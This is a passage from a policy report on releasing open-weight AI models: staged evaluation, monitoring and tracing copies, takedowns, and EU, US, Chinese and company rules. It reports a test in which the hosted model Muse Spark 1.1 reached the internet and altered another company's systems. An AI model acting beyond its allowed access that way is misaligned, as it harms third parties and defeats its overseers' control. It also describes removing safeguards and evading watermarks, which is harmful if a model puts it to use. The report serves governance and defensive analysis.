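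That information was useful with four days to spare, but incomplete. Moonshot's hosting of the model restricted the institutes to a few tests, and they had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public.

Two weeks may be too short for a thorough outside assessment. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks (22 days) after Z.ai published the model's weights, and took about as long after the release of GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had given CAISI or a similar body full access on 14 August and waited for the result, the stage would probably have lasted a week or two longer.

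### Stages that always end in release

Critics can reasonably suspect that staged release is a formality. GPT-2, gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 all ended up public, and Z.ai had announced its timetable before the evaluation was complete. In the worked example, a developer that will publish the model regardless of what it learns gets 30 from waiting instead of 40 from releasing at once, unless defenders use the time well.

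The fact that all three models were released does not prove the suspicion. If each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous and the trials were perfect, all three would pass 73% of the time (0.9³). A developer could provide better evidence by stating in writing, before the trial, which results would stop the release. Neither OpenAI nor Z.ai set out such conditions in detail when it announced these models. Thinking Machines has promised to publish stop conditions, and the framework that Z.ai co-wrote in November includes a zone in which a developer suspends release.

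A model can also stay at an early stage permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the versions most capable of building attacks, and neither company has promised to publish those weights. Their example shows that limited access can last, but it is little evidence of whether a company whose business depends on open weights would stop at that stage.

### Rivals and thieves

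While a developer waits, a competitor may publish something similar first, as the Brown students did with GPT-2. In the worked example, a perfect trial avoids 60 of expected harm, but running it subtracts 10 and the benefits lost when the developer withholds a dangerous model subtract another 10. The harm avoided falls in proportion to the chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model anyway. Waiting is still worthwhile as long as that chance is below two in three.

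Holding GLM-5.3 back would have made little difference to finding known flaws, because DeepSeek's latest open-weight model scored 83.3% at that task. But GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3 at building attacks, and it was early November before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on its new simulated networks. Z.ai might therefore have given defenders up to about ten more weeks by holding the model back. It could have kept earning money in that time from subscriptions priced at $18 to $168 a month, although competitors might have drawn away users who wanted to run a model themselves.

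Thieves could also copy the weights during the trial. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this, and that a stolen dangerous model does as much harm as a published one. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.10 × 600, or 3, which lowers the value of a perfect trial only from 80 to 77. A theft could do more harm than publication if defenders did not know about it and had no access to the model. Developers can reduce the risk by letting outside researchers study the weights on the developers' machines instead of sending them copies.

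### Who gets to prepare

Early access is valuable, and the developer decides who gets it. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, it gave them a head start of several months on attackers, but smaller security teams had to wait. Z.ai cited this in arguing for open weights, saying maintainers of free software should have advanced defensive tools too. The complaint has some basis, since Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 while investigating a break-in because safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests.

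Selected defenders can still protect people who have no access to the model. If one of them finds a flaw in Linux and its maintainers fix it, everyone who installs the update benefits. A developer can also help more people without giving them the model. Z.ai, for example, offered to scan the code of open-source projects with a GLM model if their maintainers asked.

Two weeks is a short time to fix software flaws, because someone has to check each one, write a correction and distribute it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. At the August launch, Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. According to news.baeke.info (2026), it had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, which normally means the makers are still working on a fix. Anyone who downloaded the model could find any of those flaws still unrepaired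 on 28 August by asking it to look in the same places.

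## What can be monitored or repaired once copies have spread?

Spacecraft operators depend on telemetry, the regular stream of measurements, such as temperatures, voltages and error counts, that a craft sends to the people who can repair it. Voyager 1's team traced a fault in the probe by having it send back a copy of its memory. Operators also learn from a missing signal, because they know when to expect one.

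A downloaded model sends no data back to its developer. The developer could add a reporting feature, like the crash reporting in many programs, to the software it publishes with the weights. Some users might leave it on, but anyone can run the weights with different software.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST and the views of more than 200 people at three workshops. Many of the problems it describes affect every kind of AI system. For example, companies have no agreed methods for monitoring, and customers may not want to pay for it. But the paper lists open-weight models as a separate barrier, and one participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Developers of these models have to rely on indirect signals, most of which other people collect.

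### Downloads and scans

Download counts are the easiest figures to get. A sudden rise can show that a model is spreading, but not what people are doing with it. The counts on any one site also miss copies that people get elsewhere. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, a tool that fetches models from its own library and runs them on the user's computer. Only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models.

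Researchers can also scan the internet for computers that respond as a model server would. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,000 of these in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 of them produced most of the activity. Nearly half had settings that let the model use tools, for example to run code. However, a scan finds only machines their owners have left open to the internet, so it would miss models that careful criminals or hospitals keep behind a firewall.

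### How many copies have lost their safeguards

10a Labs searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for words used to advertise models without safeguards, and used GPT-5 to sort the results. The search found 12,360 repositories (pages that hold sets of files) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 held compressed copies of such models. The rest were merged models and training datasets.

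An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on the same site, or less than 2%. Both counts are probably too low, because someone who removes a model's safeguards for their own use doesn't need to upload the result.

The pace increased in November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single typed command. People had published about 89 new originals a month before then, and published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

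These numbers do not measure how much harm the models cause. 10a Labs judged 25% of the GitHub programs to be explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous because they could have legitimate or harmful uses.

### Tracing a copy to its origin

If a dangerous model turns up under an unfamiliar name, investigators can often work out its ancestry from its weights. Models trained separately normally have unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a modified copy stays much closer to its parent than to other models. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that detect this similarity, and methods that have reconstructed a family tree from weights alone.

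Testing whether two models are related takes little compute, but testing every pair among the roughly two million models on Hugging Face would require about two trillion tests. Investigators can avoid most of that work by comparing a suspect model only with well-known base models. With current methods, they still have difficulty tracing models merged from several parents. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an old one's answers, is also difficult to detect because the new weights need not resemble the old ones.

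A watermark is a hidden mark that the developer adds before release. Some watermarks are in the model's output, where the software running the model slightly favours certain words in a pattern that a detector can recognise later. With open weights, the user controls that software and can switch the watermark off. Researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights instead, but compressing, fine-tuning or merging the model can make it undetectable.

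Other watermarks identify the model itself. The developer can add a faint pattern to the weights, or train the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. Investigators need the suspected copy's weights to look for the pattern, but they can test for the odd reply by sending the model the secret prompt. Some of these marks are fairly durable, though distillation or a combination of changes can defeat them.

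Even an accurate test raises many false alarms when investigators run it on every model on a site. If it wrongly matched one unrelated model in 1,000, checking two million models would produce about 2,000 false matches, possibly more than the number of real copies. A match is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak proof by itself.

AISI compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both are useful even though people can get around them with some effort. It expects the main obstacle to be getting hosting sites to build them in. Developers have not done much with them. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, and none mentioned ancestry tracing or watermarks in the weights.

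### Evidence from hosted models and incident reports

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for misuse of comparable hosted models. If a provider catches criminals using its model for a new kind of phishing, others are probably using open-weight models of similar ability in the same way. This monitoring reveals least about careful misusers, who can run their own copy of a model, and a monitored trial before release has the same limitation.

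Incident reports begin with harm that has already occurred. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and others keep public records of AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that these records depend heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Some were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

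Incidents are also hard to trace to a particular model. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether AI wrote it, let alone which model. Other harms are spread so thinly that no one notices them, such as when a model gives thousands of people slightly worse financial advice.

### How far use restrictions travel

Many developers publish weights under licences that forbid harmful uses, and expect those restrictions to apply to modified versions too. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone who finds a modified model can still tell what restrictions apply.

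The researchers collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used the models' descriptions, tags and names to identify more than a million links between parent and child models, for example where one was a fine-tuned or compressed version of another. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, for up to ten steps. A program checked the licences for these restrictions. Compared with human judgements, 96% of the models it flagged had restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the models that had restrictions.

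The share of descendants that still showed ethical restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps:

share remaining = 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

By this formula, about 59% remain after one step, 35% after two and 7% after five.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record was good enough to determine which rules applied to a model, whether strict or permissive. After one step, it was for only 38% of models. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the share drops below 20% there. That name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since the record is already inadequate for most models after one step.

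Licence restrictions disappear because they are not part of a model's weights. Fine-tuning carries over most of a model's abilities automatically, but whoever posts the new version has to state the restrictions again. Merging models adds to the problem. When all the parent models had restrictions, 4.5% of merged models switched to a permissive licence, compared with 6.6% when only some parents had them.

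Xu and colleagues looked for the same decline in PyPI, a large library of Python software where each package lists the others it depends on. They scored licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict). In dependency chains that started with strict packages, the average score fell to 0.42 after two steps and then roughly levelled off. This suggests that openness alone does not cause the loss, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

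The team also simulated rules that a hosting site could adopt, including one that made unlabelled models inherit their parents' restrictions. That rule had no effect on the horizon until the site applied it to at least half of the unlabelled models, partly because many models had no ancestor with a stated licence. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better. When the site enforced this requirement for 75% of unlabelled models, the horizon moved from seven steps to about 20 on average.

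The findings matter most for honest users and for anyone trying to warn them, since a criminal will ignore even a clearly visible restriction. A restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page. A safety warning on the original model's page would probably get lost in the same way, because it too spreads only if people repeat it.

### What closer monitoring would cost

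Hosting sites could check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and cloud companies could inspect what their customers run. Both would expose private information about many people who have done nothing wrong. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Even with names removed, the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them. Reporting only broad totals protects people better but can hide the rare misuse investigators are looking for.

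Close monitoring would also remove much of the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to choose open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours controls built into the chips that run models, but only with strict limits to prevent censorship and political repression. Several countries would have to agree before anyone activated a control, a log would record every use, and the powers would expire unless renewed.

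Monitoring public repositories intrudes much less on privacy, because it covers only what people have chosen to publish. It seems the better place to start, even though it misses private copies.

### Getting a corrected version into use

Many programs load a model from Hugging Face by name. By default, the site's standard software looks for the newest files under that name, so if the developer replaces the files, those programs can pick up the new version the next time they load the model. This is the closest thing open weights have to an update channel, but anyone who took over the developer's account could use it to distribute a harmful version.

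Replacing the original files does not reach users who work offline or have set their software to keep a particular version. It also does not change copies published under other names, which can greatly outnumber the originals. For example, an account called huihui-ai published 192 models without safeguards, and other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of them.

Convenience strongly affects which models people use. Dolphin, a family of models without safeguards, is used in 30% of the GitHub programs that 10a Labs found. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library, where users can install it with one command. A developer that wants people to switch to a corrected model should therefore release it in the popular compressed formats and get it into such libraries on release day.

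Even well-meaning users of ordinary software can be slow to install fixes. Microsoft published a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers. Most downloaded models lack the kind of automatic update system Windows had, so corrected weights may spread even more slowly, unless users were already about to switch to a newer model.

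### Taking files down

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day. The team explained that it had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they posted their own copies online, so even this quick withdrawal came too late to remove the model from circulation.

Hosting sites can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single number in the weights gives the file a new hash, and compressing a model changes nearly all of them. Sites also have to decide what to remove. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Hugging Face had flagged only about one in six of the models without safeguards as breaking its content policy, and it marked those with a warning label.

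Removing copies from the largest redistributors could have more effect. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. One of them, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, about 11% of the total. 10a Labs does not report whether anyone reposted them.

10a Labs stresses that these models survive because copies exist across many accounts, formats and sites. But its figures suggest that Hugging Face could make them much less convenient to obtain, at least for a while, by acting on three accounts. It would have to choose individual files carefully, because one of those accounts hosts more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary.

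Takedowns can also make monitoring harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access alone moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. 10a Labs could count these models only because people had posted them on a site that anyone can search. Sites should therefore keep records of what they remove and share those records with researchers.

### Asking the companies that run the model

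Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the model for them. That company knows which model it is serving and can replace it for all its customers at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An agreement with one large provider could protect more people than a public warning.

Cloud companies that only rent out computers can see who is paying and how much computing power each customer uses, but usually not which model is running. They can still investigate specific complaints and close accounts.

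Some companies will not want to act on a developer's warning that a model's refusals have failed, because they sell access to models that rarely refuse. Venice.ai, for example, offers 144 models, including some that it advertises as uncensored. It paid the creator of the Dolphin models to make one that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests.

### Strengthening the targets

Even when nobody can withdraw a dangerous model, people can defend against the attacks it helps with. Such defenses are the only remedy that works against private copies nobody knows about, and they also protect against other models with the same abilities.

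A developer that learns its model can exploit a software flaw should tell the software's maker before warning the public, so that the maker can prepare a fix. Operators of hospitals and other essential services may need help installing the fix quickly.

One way to defend against biological threats is to strengthen the screening of orders for custom DNA. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. This can stop someone who has learned from a model what to order but cannot make the DNA themselves, unless they find a supplier that does not screen orders.

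Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. Before the team published its results, several of the software's makers updated their tools, without having to find or change any copies of the AI models. The updated tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

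### What to prepare before release

Tse and colleagues mention proposals for emergency response plans and shared warning systems, but do not describe a plan in detail. A developer could start with a public contact point for reports of bad behaviour and security flaws, monitored even at weekends. Outsiders will often find faults first, but Casper and colleagues note that some major developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith. Without that promise, researchers may decide it is safer not to report what they find.

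The developer should also agree in advance with hosting sites and large providers on whom to call, what evidence they need and how quickly they will act. A site that requires an account for downloads could agree to warn everyone who downloaded a model, and would not need to share their names with the developer.

The developer has to put any watermark in the weights before anyone copies them. It should also keep the hashes of the official files and everything it needs to train and compress a corrected version.

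The plan should name the person who can order a takedown and specify who is warned first. Software makers and hosts would usually be warned before the public, since people who might misuse the model will also read a public warning. A developer could also rehearse, as NASA Goddard's teams do. The rehearsal could involve replacing a harmless test model on every site that will carry the real one. The developer should time the exercise in hours, since a day was too long for WizardLM-2.

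## What do laws and company policies require when recall is impossible?

Product-safety laws usually rely on the maker being able to repair its product or take it back. The EU's AI Act follows this pattern by giving regulators the power to recall AI models, with no exception for models whose weights anyone can download.

### The EU's power to recall a model

The power covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can hold talks with the provider first, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall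 as the most extreme of these measures. The Act calls the measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 93.

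The Act does not explain how a provider could recall published weights. It defines recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. For those, recall means any measure "aiming" to get the product back, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definition applied to models, a developer might comply just by making a serious attempt, such as deleting the official files, ending its own hosted service and asking other sites to remove their copies. The result would resemble Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2, which came too late to stop people from copying the model.

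A recall order could still reduce use of the model. A hospital or bank that learned of the order would probably stop using the model, and large cloud companies might stop offering it.

### What the EU requires before release

The Act's other duties matter more for open weights, because a developer can carry out most of them while it still has the only copy. The Act exempts providers of some free and open-source models from writing the technical documentation it requires of others, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which include the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

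The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. As a rule of thumb,

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion for each token. By this formula, a model with that design would cross the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly the amount some leading developers have used.

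Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them as a misuser might, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The developer of an open-weight model can report only the incidents it hears about.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Mistral committed to the Code and Meta declined, but the Act binds both companies. Özcan and colleagues note that, because published weights are hard to monitor, the Code concentrates on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model.

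The Code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide how much risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later gains in ability, tests that failed to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. These are similar to the three allowances in the worked example above, but the Code gives no figures for them. Safeguards have to withstand fine-tuning as well as clever prompts, given how the provider distributes the model. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has more to prove, even though the Code sets no separate limit for open weights.

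The weak point is timing, because the AI Act does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Signatories to the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the day they put a model on the market, and in some circumstances can send the full version up to 15 working days later. If officials then found a serious problem in the report, they could still have a hosted model fixed, but people might already have been copying an open-weight model's files for three weeks.

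### When someone else becomes responsible

Someone who changes a model enough can become its provider under the EU AI Act, with legal duties of their own. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Removing safeguards takes far less computing than a third of the original training. The longest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 300 million tokens to retrain models that had learned from 550 billion. Reaching a third would have taken about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as many. Those models were too small for the rules to cover, but the proportion shows how much retraining an attacker could do without becoming a provider. A tool like Heretic, which removes a model's refusals with one command, uses far less computing still.

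The threshold is mainly meant to spare a small company that adapts a model to its own work from the paperwork of a large developer, and it makes sense for that purpose. Other laws still apply to anyone who uses a modified copy for fraud or hacking. But the threshold leaves a gap, because the original developer has no control over the modified copy and the person who modified it may have no duties under the rules for models.

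### A law that depends on updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act shows what regulators can ask for when a product can be updated. It covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers have to provide free security updates for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. Where possible, the product should install these updates automatically unless the owner opts out. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties start in December 2027.

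Lawmakers did not design the Cyber Resilience Act for model weights, and it is unclear whether weights published on their own would count as a product under it. A similar duty for weights would have some value. For example, a developer's promise to publish corrected versions for five years would help a clinic know how long it can rely on a model. But the law works for a baby monitor because updates reach the device without the owner doing anything. A developer of open weights could meet every deadline while most existing copies remained uncorrected.

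### The United States

The US government set up a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026 and published little about it. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excluded open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He attributed this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In his view, the exclusion gave them more than they needed.

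MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, uses Meta's models to show why the exclusion is odd. During a cybersecurity test, an error by the testing company let the hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no reason why that plan should exempt the later model from the same testing. Arguably, it should be tested more, since Meta could not correct copies that people had already downloaded.

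California's SB 53, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. SB 53 covers both open-weight and hosted models, and does not require developers to be able to recall or shut down either. A developer that describes its reasoning honestly can therefore release a dangerous model and still comply with the law.

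An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could never do this for other people's copies, and legislators narrowed the clause to copies under the developer's own control. Developers could then comply, but the clause no longer covered the copies that nobody could shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the size and cost of models rather than on how people use them.

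In July 2024, the US federal agency NTIA advised monitoring open-weight models but not yet restricting them. It saw a problem with waiting for evidence, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Proof that a model's weights should have stayed private might therefore arrive only after their release.

### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to the dangers specific to advanced AI. Under the Measures, a company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter to the authorities. A company that runs someone else's open-weight model for the public controls the service and can do all this, but the model's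 original developer cannot do it for copies on other people's machines.

More recent Chinese guidance addresses open release directly. TC260, the standards committee behind the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, recommends that developers work more closely with open-source communities. Tse and colleagues report that the committee calls for clearer rules on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and who is responsible for security. This advice concerns sharing responsibility after release, whereas the EU's Code mostly covers what a developer must establish beforehand.

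### What developers' own policies say

Since no government examines every model before release, much depends on the developer's own policy. Most large developers have published a framework that sets levels of dangerous ability and describes what the company will do if a model reaches them.

| Framework | Is the limit lower for open weights? | What changes when the developer publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
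| Meta | No | Tests must include attackers who retrain the model |
| OpenAI | No | The company may have to assess an existing model again |
| Google DeepMind | No | There is no separate rule |
| Z.ai and Concordia AI | Yes, by an unstated amount | Developers assume that most safeguards will be lost |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, lists the release of weights as a change that can make an earlier assessment out of date. OpenAI went further in practice with gpt-oss, when Wallace and colleagues judged their worst-case tests against the same "High" level that applies to all OpenAI models. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could later tighten the safeguards on a hosted model, but not on weights it had already released.

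The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat model weights mainly as something to protect from theft, because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards. This is also a reason not to publish the weights of any model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, although the framework does not state this as a rule.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the European developer Mistral had published a policy for filtering users' requests but no plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities. Mistral has committed to the EU Code, which should require more for any model with systemic risk.

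### Meta's framework in detail

Meta publishes some of its advanced models and keeps others closed. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, has three risk levels: "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". A model is "high" if, without safeguards, it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe such as a large biological attack. Meta can release such a model only after showing that its safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". Meta says these standards are the same for open and closed releases.

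Meta tests hosted and open-weight models differently, however. For a hosted model, it considers attackers who can only send requests. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can continue the model's training, and Meta itself trains the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. This could be a much stricter standard. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the requests in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40% under each of a typical set of attacks. On a different test, even the tamper-resistant TAR model refused only 36% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. If Meta applied its example thresholds to retrained copies, it could hardly publish any model that reached "high" for biology.

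The cybersecurity test fits open weights less well. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of several fairly simple hacking challenges. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is "moderate or lower" without running harder tests. A model with a 5% chance of solving each challenge per attempt would solve about 40% of them in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and pass, but it would solve more than 99% in 100 attempts. Someone running their own copy can make those extra attempts unnoticed, so a limit of ten suits a hosted model better.

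The second version is stricter than the first about which models count as "high" or "critical". Originally, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now a substantial contribution is enough, so more models should qualify. But the second version is looser about how the company responds to a "high" rating, which changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This change is reasonable for a hosted model, because the company can add filters and watch for misuse, but the old wording was clearer about what would happen with open weights.

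Meta also promised to publish a safety report for each advanced model. This addresses an earlier criticism by Özcan and colleagues that the company released its best open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework.

Muse Spark Open is a test of the policy. Meta judged that the first Muse Spark probably reached "high" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could not rule out "high" in those fields or in cybersecurity. It released both as hosted models with several layers of protection. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the open version received extra safety training and met the thresholds for release under the company's renamed framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

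Extra training is the safeguard that fine-tuning removes most easily. The release would be consistent with the April policy if retrained copies stayed below "high", or if the refusals survived retraining, but the announcement gives neither as the reason. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon", though people could already download the weights.

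Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary.

### Should open weights have their own rules?

The main argument for separate rules is that a regulator can wait until after launch to investigate a hosted model, but if it waits until a model's weights are open, it can only limit the damage. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks, with stronger evidence required for more capable models.

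Opponents reply that strict rules would mostly burden the people who obey them. Fortune (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that restricting access to foreign open models would not be "an effective solution". In Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he calls it a mistake to restrict the current open-source ecosystem and warns against concentrating control of AI in a few hands. Meta was about to resume publishing models when he said this, so it had a commercial interest in the issue. But the opponents' concern is reasonable, since a company that cannot get an American or European open-weight model may choose a Chinese one.

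Another objection is that requiring safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them through the provider's service. This is true but not very persuasive, because the provider can notice and close the account. A better answer is that reviewers can test how dangerous the model becomes after worst-case modification, instead of relying on safeguards, and stop the release if the result is too dangerous.

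To stop a release, governments must be able to ban the model, and MacCarthy thinks they could enforce a ban better than critics suppose. He argues that people would still need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a large cloud company to run them, and that American law can regulate both. He underestimates how easily people can share files in other ways, as Mistral did with BitTorrent. But he is right about ordinary businesses, which would have little reason to risk using a banned model. A ban would do more to reduce accidents and casual misuse than to stop a determined group.

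He accepts that the law has much less effect abroad. He proposes making safety review a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, and using that requirement as leverage in talks with China. The two countries already cooperate against online scam centres and child abuse networks, and he thinks they could do the same for narrow, technical AI dangers. Such an agreement would also reduce competitive pressure, because a developer that held back a dangerous model would have less reason to fear that a foreign rival would publish one.

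Separate rules could also be too strict. NTIA warned against restricting open-weight models more heavily than other technology with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It also said that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. Both points are compatible with a single limit on acceptable harm for all models, as long as developers have to show that a model will stay within it under the conditions of its release. A hosted model could meet that limit partly through monitoring and the ability to withdraw it. An open-weight model would have to meet it without either, so developers of open-weight models would have to do more to comply, even if the law did not mention open weights.
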